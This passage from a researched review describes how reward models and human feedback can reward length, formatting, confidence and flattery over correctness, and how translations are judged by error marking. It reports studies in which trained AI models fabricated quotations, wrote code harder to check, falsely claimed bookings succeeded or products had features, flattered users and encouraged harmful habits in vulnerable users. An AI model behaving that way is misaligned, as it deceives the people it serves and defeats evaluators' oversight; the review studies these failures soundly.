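Other steps can strengthen it. Suppose three independent raters vote on each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. The correct answer's share falls from 46% to 44%, and after training the model gives the wrong answer 92% of the time. The majority label also omits how close the vote was. *Diverging Preferences*, a study of disagreement among raters, found that Bradley-Terry reward models fail to distinguish a unanimous choice from a majority one, and tend to favour one answer heavily even when raters were divided.

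### Length

A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it must learn which features raters usually prefer. It can easily detect length, but it may lack the knowledge needed to judge correctness.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, examined this with three collections of comparisons. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to open questions. The Stack Exchange collection compares technical answers by their upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both replies, with instructions designed to make one worse. For each collection, the researchers trained a reward model, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter language model with PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm.

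| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the last row by sorting answers from before and after PPO into groups of similar length and measuring how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups. Few of the old and new WebGPT answers were similar in length, so the researchers repeated the test with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer. The share of the increase not due to length was still only 15%.

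The preference for longer answers in the WebGPT data was mild. But if a reward model learned that preference and nothing else, training with β = 0.1 would turn even odds between a short and a long answer into odds of nearly ten to one for the long one.

The reward models also relied on length more than the data seemed to warrant. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently each reward model ranked the two answers in every training pair. Each model barely learned to separate the answers in most pairs. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model ranked confidently and correctly, and the shorter one in pairs it ranked confidently but wrongly. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have taught the reward models to rely on length.

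Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. AI judges compared the trained model's answers with answers from before training. On WebGPT, they preferred the trained model's answers 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary PPO. The figures were 59% and 58% on Stack Exchange, and 64% and 63% on RLCD.

PPO improved more than length. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the untrained WebGPT model, the answers were longer than those from length-only training, but the judges preferred them only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to write at length. The AI judges may also have preferred longer answers.

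A reward model can learn to favour length even when the preferred answers in its training data are shorter on average. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the preferred answers in the training data averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, including the request. The standard reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.533 with length on a separate benchmark. Some of that correlation may reflect quality, if the longer answers in the benchmark were better.

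### Bold text and lists

Very few training examples are enough to create a preference for formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with 71,600 pairs of answers and removed those containing the format under study. They then added a small number of pairs in which both answers had the same content and the formatted one was always labelled "preferred". They tested each reward model on 200 further pairs per format that differed only in formatting. An unbiased model should score the formatted version higher half the time.

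| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

With 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs in the data, the win rates were 83.0% for bold and 80.0% for lists. When Zhang and colleagues left the ordinary formatted answers in, the rates were 89.0% and 92.5%. Li and colleagues, who followed the same recipe, report the same two rates for data with 0.7% mislabelled bold pairs and 1.4% mislabelled list pairs. The rise for lists from 80.0% to 92.5% suggests that the ordinary data already favoured lists, and that the added pairs were not the only cause of the preference.

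The Bradley-Terry formula helps explain why so few pairs can have an effect. It uses only the difference between two rewards, so anything the two answers share cancels out. In the added pairs, only formatting could explain the label, and after the filtering no other pairs contradicted that pattern.

As in Soumik's formatting test, even a tiny bonus for layout could decide every pair of this kind. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained language models with the biased reward models. The trained models used more bold text and lists than before, even though one had already used both heavily. Training that model with the reward model that had no added pairs also increased its formatting.

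Formatting increased more when the reward model kept scoring the language model's newest answers, as it does in PPO and in a repeated version of DPO. After one round with 20,000 pairs, repeated DPO produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did with 60,000. According to Zhang and colleagues, this happens because adding a list is easier to learn than improving the content.

Not all reward models favor bold text and emojis. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo and six open models, and six of the seven chose the bold version at least 77% of the time. The seventh chose it only 37.5% of the time. The models chose the version with emojis between 15% and 97% of the time.

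### Confidence and other biases in current reward models

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour confident answers. They added random confidence scores, from 0 to 10, to the answers in a reward model benchmark. When two copies of an answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with a score of 7 or more to the one with 3 or less, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had the low score and the worse one the high score, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

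Preference data rarely contain such scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn this from raters' reactions to numbers. They may instead have learned to favour confident wording and applied the same preference to the scores.

Leng and colleagues also compared language models before and after preference training on a common-sense quiz. Before training, the models stated a range of confidence levels, but afterward they stayed mostly near the top of the scale. This fits the preliminary evidence from Hosking and colleagues that RLHF makes answers more assertive. High confidence does less harm, though, if accuracy also rises. For a Llama model, ordinary PPO narrowed the gap between stated confidence and accuracy in 9 of 12 tests, apparently because the model got more answers right. For a Mistral model, the gap changed little in most tests.

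These biases have survived in newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested one older reward model and four that were at or near the top of a leading benchmark:

- **Hedging.** All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the correct answer had this introduction and the wrong one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.
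- **Agreement with the user.** Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
- **Length.** On school maths problems, the older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer had an ordinary length, but often chose it when it was nearly three times as long. Several newer ones had the opposite fault and were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was long.
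- **Familiar style.** Rewards rose or fell with how typical a text was of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

The hedging result is more serious than a preference between two versions of the same answer, because tone sometimes outweighed correctness. The length result shows that a bias can change direction. The developers of the newer reward models had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. Fein and colleagues did not train language models with these reward models, so their figures do not show how much of each bias a trained model would acquire.

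### What post-training does to writing style

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing models before and after *post-training*, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, including RLHF. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* made this comparison by having both versions continue the same human-written openings of news articles, essays, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. The continuations had to be about as long as the human originals.

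The detector Pangram classified 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts as AI-written, but only 9.2% of the texts from before post-training. Another detector, GPTZero, classified 84.5% and 2.9% as AI-written. The word sequences that the post-trained models' texts shared with a large collection of pre-2023 text were also shorter. So most of the recognizable AI style appears during post-training, after the model has learned to write.

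Some of the difference came from the prompts, because the post-trained models received a chat-style request while the others received only the opening text. When three post-trained models were also given only the opening text, their detection rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher than those of their earlier versions. The comparison cannot show how much raters' preferences contributed, since post-training also includes example answers, safety policies and formatting conventions.

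An AI judge found post-trained text more relevant than the earlier version's in 97% of comparisons and more fluent in 94%. The researchers then removed one pattern of internal activity that distinguished post-trained models from their earlier versions. For seven of 11 models, the detection rate of Pangram, an AI-text detector, fell by more than 70 percentage points. In a small check with 60 comparisons, people found the altered text somewhat less fluent but, on average, just as relevant. The AI judge found some loss of relevance, so removing the pattern may affect substance as well as style. None of these comparisons measured factual correctness.

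### How much of the learned weight is deserved

Length and layout often help readers. A longer answer can contain more information, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, and in the test of Colombian law the models that wrote more were usually more correct. A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow. Lamparth and colleagues describe such features as partly informative about quality. A reward model that ignored them would lose useful evidence, and correcting for them can also do damage, as it did in the newer reward models that mark down long correct answers.

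A feature that is good evidence of quality in existing answers can be a poor target for training. Suppose longer answers win 60% of comparisons because the people who wrote them had more to say. Length then helps a reward model predict which answer will win. But once training rewards length, a language model can lengthen any answer by repeating itself. Length then indicates much less about content, while the reward model still gives the same bonus for it.

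Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to score long and short answers differently, as long as length doesn't lead it to score a wrong answer above a correct one. By that standard, choosing the bold version of a correct answer over the plain version may be harmless, or even right if readers find it clearer. It is a fault to penalize a correct answer for being long or hedged so heavily that a wrong one scores higher.

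Even when polish deserves the reward it gets, training can favor wrong answers if raters miss too many errors. In the invented example, suppose that raters also choose the polished version 90% of the time when both answers are correct, and rightly so, because it is easier to read. Under the Bradley-Terry model, polish is then worth 2.2 points of reward. If the rewards for polish and correctness add up, correctness is worth 2.0 points when raters notice 40% of the errors and 2.8 points when they notice 60%. A polished wrong answer therefore scores higher than a plain correct one in the first case, but not in the second. A developer who wanted to keep the readable style could leave the reward for polish alone and help raters find more of the errors.

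## Whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing

Training a model for people's approval may make them more likely to accept its wrong answers, which is a stronger claim than that training can raise polish without raising correctness. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by measuring how well people could judge a model's answers before and after RLHF, and found a large effect. Other researchers later found that in one of the study's two tasks, both the model and the reward model had lacked the text they needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

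### Reading and programming against the clock

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is whether an output is correct. The human reward is whether a person with limited time judges it correct. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that person's judgment, used because asking people about every output during training would cost too much. If the training reward has the same weaknesses as human judgment, a model that learns to exploit it may also win more approval from people without being correct more often.

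The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The programming task used a collection called APPS. The model wrote a Python program for each problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed every official test, of which there were 34 per problem on average.

For reading, the researchers trained one model with a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and another with a general one, trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers based the training reward only on whether a program passed the two simplest official tests. This reward correlated with people's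 verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more closely than true correctness did (0.49).

Wen and colleagues dropped candidates who did badly in a practice round, which left 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model had produced an output.

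| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False positive rate after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

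Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted. It covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in accuracy cannot explain its increase.

The evaluators did not become careless. The readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more mistakes with the trained model. The evidence is weakest for programming, where the result comes from ten people and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

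The reading task was close to guesswork from the start. Most people need well over ten minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so in three minutes the evaluators could only search the passage for relevant lines. Random guessing would have made them wrong 50% of the time. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, and more than 50% of the time afterward.

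As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the substitute rewards. In the reading task, the true reward depended only on the answer chosen, not the argument for it, and evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. This suggests that flaws in the substitute rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made wrong answers more convincing.

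### How the wrong outputs passed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Its inventions were sometimes nonsensical or unrelated to its answer before training, but became more persuasive afterward. On a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, both versions chose the wrong answer, that publishers would have more funds. The untrained version argued loosely about subscriptions and fees, while the trained version presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with figures for the billions that open access would add to the British and American economies. An evaluator agreed with the trained version and cited those figures.

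Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated, but a reader could have rejected it without checking the source, because a gain to the national economy doesn't show that publishers gained. The trained model also argued more consistently. The untrained one sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, so evaluators could tell that something was wrong.

In programming, the trained model's incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces that divide a program into readable steps. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%. The evaluators easily found the mistake in the untrained model's program because it was clearly organized, but the trained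 model's program passed every test they wrote.

These programs gained approval while becoming harder to read, so polish cannot explain the programming result. Their errors were harder to find, and the evaluators missed them. The reading result fits the concern about polish better, since a coherent argument with apparent quotations looks better than a muddled one.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran Wen and colleagues' reading task with the original code and the general reward model. Training reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The model that Wen and colleagues published as their starting point already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

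The explanation was in the code, which cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before the language model saw it. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the shortened versions. The reward models received the question, the two options and the language model's argument, but no part of the story.

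The language model therefore usually had to guess, and the reward model could score only how good the argument sounded, not whether the guess was right. This is the extreme case of the earlier example in which raters notice too few errors for training to favour the correct answer.

The original paper did not discuss either problem. Its appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, even though the language model received part of it. Readers could hardly have worked out what had happened.

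Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the training reward increased. A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, but both are large improvements, whereas the original experiment found none.

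Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text caused all of the *reward hacking*, in which the model raised its training reward without doing the task better. One of their own tests counts against this. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the training reward rose. Changing the model and prompts was therefore enough to stop the decline, but they did not test those two changes separately.

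That test also used a narrow definition of reward hacking, which required accuracy to fall. A model that guessed as often as before but argued for its guesses more persuasively would not count, although that is roughly what Wen and colleagues reported. Only human evaluators could show whether this had happened again, and the critique included no new human study, so it leaves open how convincing people would have found either new model's wrong answers.

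The repaired experiment covers one of the three cases. Each run took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, close to the most the researchers could afford. Their prompts also describe an automatic check that marks a quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word. This check, which the people in the original study did not have, makes invented quotations less useful to the model.

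For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the training code had shortened roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. The limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, which would explain some of the loss of readability without any pressure to mislead. They did not repeat the training with longer limits. The programming reward was also less defective than the reading reward because it came from running the program. A correct program would always have earned it, although many incorrect ones could too.

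### The reply, and what the experiment still supports

The original team defended both choices. They said they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real people with limited time cannot check a long source for every answer. They also said that shortened texts are common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may well use them.

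The first point is partly right. The evaluators' results before training show that a rater with three minutes and a 5,000-token passage can't judge answers much better than a reward model without the passage. But Chandna and colleagues note that the earlier studies behind the design gave judges other ways to check an argument. And imitating a hurried rater doesn't require hiding the passage from the model that has to answer. Even if the practice is common, developers gain nothing by training a model on questions it can't answer.

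The critique gives no reason to doubt the human verdicts, which show that people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. In the reading task, though, the model usually had no way to know the answer, and the judge used to train it could not check the answer either. The task also did not let the model decline to answer, so making a better argument was almost the only way to earn more reward. *The Policy Cliff* goes beyond this evidence when it presents the result as an illusion "inherent in standard RLHF pipelines".

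In the control run, training on the true reward improved accuracy on the reading task, which should have been difficult if that run used the same shortened stories. The model may have learned to use clues in the wording of the options, or the gain may have come from the remaining questions.

### When the model has the answer

Other experiments tell us more about models that could have told the truth. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to advise customers on purchases, restaurants and courses. In the shopping version, only the assistant could see the features of the three products. The customer, played by another language model, decided what to buy and then compared the service with that of another assistant. The researchers used these preferences to train the assistants.

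Each purchase also had a true utility. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed. Otherwise it was

lowest price of a suitable product / price the customer paid

so a customer who pays $1,000 when a suitable television was available for $500 gets a utility of 0.5. During training on immediate reactions, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell, and with Llama 2 it ended below zero. In one example, the customer wanted a television with 8K resolution. None of the three had it, but the trained assistant claimed that two of them did.

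Unlike the model in the reading task, this assistant had the correct information. The judge's ignorance was enough for the false claim to be rewarded. When simulated customers learned how their purchase had turned out before giving feedback, satisfaction and utility rose together. In a study with real people, Liang and colleagues found that assistants trained on this delayed feedback produced higher true utility and less regret than those trained on immediate reactions. However, the people only tested the finished assistants, and the training feedback came from a language model.

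*Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined the language of such assistants more closely. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating. Four kinds of misleading language became more common in the shopping test. Only one of them, empty rhetoric, is mainly a matter of polish. The others were vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

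For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models and stated their opinions before and after. They trained a reward model on earlier conversations with real people to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect.

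For two Llama models, this selection shifted opinions by a further 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. An AI system with web search checked the claims, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Both effects are small, but they come from real people whose opinions changed rather than from simulated customers.

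The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product. Persuasive conversations contained more factual claims, whether true or false, and selection by the reward model added about one claim per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Another method, training the models to imitate persuasive conversations, raised accuracy by 4.89 points and barely changed persuasion.

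The experiment selected replies for changing people's political opinions rather than for winning their approval, and choosing among 12 replies does not change the language model itself. It therefore tests a related claim, that selecting text for its effect on people can lower accuracy even when nobody rewards falsehood.

### Feedback from users

In ordinary RLHF, the preferences come from paid annotators working under instructions. Developers can train them, give them sources and pay them to take their time. *User feedback* comes from people reacting to their own conversations, for example by pressing a thumbs-up button. Users know better than annotators what they wanted from an answer, but they have no duty to check it, and they may reward an answer for making them feel good.

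Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products, and limit their doubts to annotator feedback. The two kinds of feedback aren't always distinct. The general reward model in the disputed experiment was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare answers to their own questions.

The best-known failure in a product came in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

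OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. In a shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

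The same user preferences therefore influenced both the training and the trial that was supposed to catch mistakes in training. How much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed is unknown, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no comparison with and without the new reward. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment.

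Flattery is also different from polish. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who told GPT-4o that they felt like both a god and a prophet. The model congratulated them on "something very big". It could have agreed or expressed concern in either clumsy or elegant prose, so the fault was in what it told the user.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta that comes closer to isolating the effect of user feedback. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would mark a reply with a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight this reward had relative to the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned real users to each version.

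| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users mark only about one message in a thousand with a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 1.3 hearts per thousand messages instead of 1. The most visible change was in polish. The model's replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they stayed about the same length, apparently because the researchers had made sure the new reward model gave little extra reward for length.

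The rise in "bye" is a clear case of a spurious feature. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a farewell predicts hearts in the training data. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and kept repeating it when a user typed something unclear. Han and colleagues measured helpfulness with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences and did not check the facts in the replies. Their experiment shows that users' approval can rise while a different measure of quality falls, but it does not show that users believed more falsehoods.

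Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied falsehoods directly, though with simulated users. One of their assistants had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. The users couldn't see the tool's output, and they tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the assistant often claimed the booking had succeeded.

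In another test, the assistant played a therapist, and some simulated users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits such as drug use. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the assistant learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and encourage their habits, while it gave everyone else sound advice. The descriptions made vulnerable users easier to identify than they might be in reality. But if a deployed model learned to do the same, a developer who looked only at average ratings or a small sample of conversations could easily miss it.

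## Evaluation methods that direct judges to errors

In most of these experiments, the judge reacted to an answer as a whole, so a pleasant or persuasive answer could win approval even if it was wrong. An evaluator can give the judge a more specific task, such as marking errors or answering questions from the text. For some kinds of output, a computer can check the answer without assessing the prose.

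### Marking errors in translations

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a general framework that evaluators adapt to their needs. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) sets out a version for news and other general text. Professional translators read the source and the translation with the whole document in view, highlight every error and assign each one a category. The main categories are accuracy, fluency, terminology, style and locale (the format of names, dates and currencies).

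They also choose a severity. A major error is a real mistake in meaning or grammar, a minor one is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral one is a matter of taste. A formula then converts the errors into penalty points:

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to annotate | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, so its score runs from 0 (perfect) to 25. The final score is the average over all annotators.

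In the leaflet example, "Patients should take this medicine with food" contains one major accuracy error and gets 5 penalty points. Suppose another translation is clumsy and reads "Patients not should take this medicine together with foods ." An annotator might mark a minor grammar error for the word order, a minor style error for "foods" and a minor punctuation error for the stray space. The clumsy translation would then get only 2.1 points and rank higher, without anyone having to decide how much fluency matters in general.

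But the result depends on the severities. If an annotator called the word order a major error, the clumsy version would get 6.1 points and the dangerous translation would rank higher. Many MQM schemes also have a "critical" level for errors worse than major. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because its meaning depends on the context. Without it, a reversed medical instruction is penalized no more than a serious grammar mistake, so an evaluator of leaflets would probably want to restore it.

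### How professional annotation changed the rankings

Freitag and colleagues applied this method to news translations from the 2020 WMT conference, with six professionals for each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. Each pair had ten translations of the same texts, including two or three by people. WMT's own English-to-German ratings came from researchers and translators, while its Chinese-to-English ratings came from crowdworkers who compared each translation with a reference translation and did not see the Chinese source.

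| Translation | Rank in WMT's ratings | Rank in MQM | MQM points per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *English to German* | | | |
| Human translation B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human translation A | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku system | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO system | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |
| *Chinese to English* | | | |
| Human translation B | 9 | 2 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans system | 1 | 3 | 5.03 |
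| DiDi system | 2 | 9 | 5.48 |

In the MQM results, every human translation ranked above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, the MQM rankings were negatively correlated with those from WMT's human raters. Most automatic metrics agreed with the MQM professionals better than WMT's raters did.

This comparison changed both the raters and their task. To separate the two effects, Freitag and colleagues had another six professionals per language pair rate each segment from 0 to 6 without marking errors. These professionals also ranked the human translations first and the systems in much the same order as MQM. Crowdworkers using the same scale ranked a machine first for Chinese to English and human translation B seventh. Most of the correction to the rankings therefore seems to have come from the raters' expertise. Marking errors added precision by showing larger gaps between human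 and machine translations, and it required raters to justify their scores.

Polish was probably not the main reason for the original errors either. Linguists produced the paraphrase by rewording a human translation as freely as they could, and it finished last in WMT's ratings. Freitag and colleagues take this as support for the idea that non-professionals prefer literal translations, which are easier to check.

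MQM can score fluency and accuracy separately. Among the English-German systems, eTranslation had the fewest penalty points for fluency but ranked below three other systems for accuracy, and Tohoku had the fewest for accuracy. Accuracy dominates the total score even without an explicit weight, because annotators rated 24% of the accuracy errors in German as major, compared with 2% of the fluency errors. Ranking the systems by accuracy points alone gave almost the same order as the full score.

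The main drawback is the amount of professional annotation required. Freitag and colleagues estimated that reaching a rank correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from the full data would take 951 annotated segments per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. Annotators also differ in strictness. For Chinese to English, the most lenient gave an average of 3.5 penalty points per segment and the strictest 6.3, so a fair comparison requires the same people to judge the same passages from every system.

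### Judging whole documents

Some errors are noticeable only when judges read the surrounding text. Another team had reported that its Chinese-English system matched professional translators. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) repeated the comparison in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, using professional translators as raters. The raters chose between the human and the machine translation, both for isolated sentences in random order and for entire news articles. Half of them judged adequacy against the Chinese source, and the others judged fluency from the English alone.

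| Choices in favour of the machine | Single sentences | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 50% | 37% |
| Fluency | 32% | 22% |

When judging adequacy, the raters had no significant preference between the human and machine translations of single sentences, but they clearly preferred the human translation of whole documents. One six-sentence article was about an app that the human translator consistently called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation contained three different names for it: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who saw those sentences separately, in random order, could hardly have noticed that all three names referred to the same app.

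Agreement between raters was low, with Cohen's kappa between 0.13 and 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The system also translated one sentence at a time, so the gap may be smaller for current models that read a whole document. Unexpectedly, raters preferred the human version more strongly for fluency than for adequacy. Läubli and colleagues suspect that raters who were native Chinese speakers were more tolerant of literal English.

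### Error marking at WMT in 2025 and 2026

WMT now shows annotators whole documents or long sections of them, but it has replaced full MQM with a cheaper method for most languages. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators highlight errors and mark each as major or minor, without categorizing them, and then score the segment from 0 to 100. Highlighting the errors first is meant to help them score more carefully. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports ESA results for 14 language pairs and MQM results for two.

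Annotators took 23 to 101 seconds per segment, depending on the language pair, and a typical segment had about 100 words. On a shared set of segments, the correlation between annotators was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, although the annotators for those two languages were experienced in evaluating translations.

Human evaluation corrected the automatic ranking of the system Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had come first for all but one language pair. Human judges placed it in the middle of the table for Japanese and gave it 3.2 out of 100 for Egyptian Arabic, compared with 78.5 for the human translation. Kocmi and colleagues note that many systems wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, an error that metrics without information about the target language would probably miss. They also note that the developers had used a neural metric and an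 AI judge as training signals, and the automatic ranking included scorers closely related to both. The automatic scores exaggerated the system's lead, but it was still the best of the smaller open models for ten language pairs.

Judges who mark errors can miss what makes a text good. Literary passages received the highest scores at WMT25, and Kocmi and colleagues suggest that annotators may score a translation highly because it contains no errors, even if it loses the author's voice.

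In 2025, the WMT organizers used automatic metrics to decide which systems people would judge. For 2026, they planned to have people judge nearly every system, using a contrastive form of ESA that shows several translations side by side (WMT26, 2026). *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this method with professional translators and ten English-Japanese translations. Showing three translations at once cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 20 to 17 points, and the ranking of systems became slightly more stable.

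Zouhar and colleagues hoped that an error noticed in one translation would help annotators find errors in the others. But the average number of errors marked per segment fell from 1.9 to 1.5, so the faster method may also be less thorough. A strong translation on the same screen also slightly lowered the scores of the others. The scoring guide makes it hard to separate polish from correctness, since it describes meaning and naturalness together at most levels. A score of 85 or more, for instance, requires both complete transfer of meaning and perfectly natural language. The guide has no obvious place for a perfectly natural translation with the wrong meaning, although the lowest level mentions "violation of meaning".

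The WMT26 data have the same limitation. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the release contains 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems, all with an empty category field, so researchers cannot calculate separate scores for accuracy and fluency as they could with MQM. Severity ratings still partly separate the two. The instructions for a related WMT26 task give awkward phrasing as an example of a minor error and describe a major error as one that confuses the meaning or misrepresents the source.

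### How many errors annotators and AI judges miss

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's ESA annotations with those from RATE, a new method that uses highly skilled professional translators. According to *Beyond Prompts* (2026), RATE has five severity levels and scores accuracy and fluency separately. The RATE annotators marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, while WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors found with RATE. Annotators in a separate round of ESA marked 52% of the RATE errors. Some of the additional RATE errors may be matters of taste, but the difference between the two ESA rounds suggests that results depend heavily on who marks the errors.

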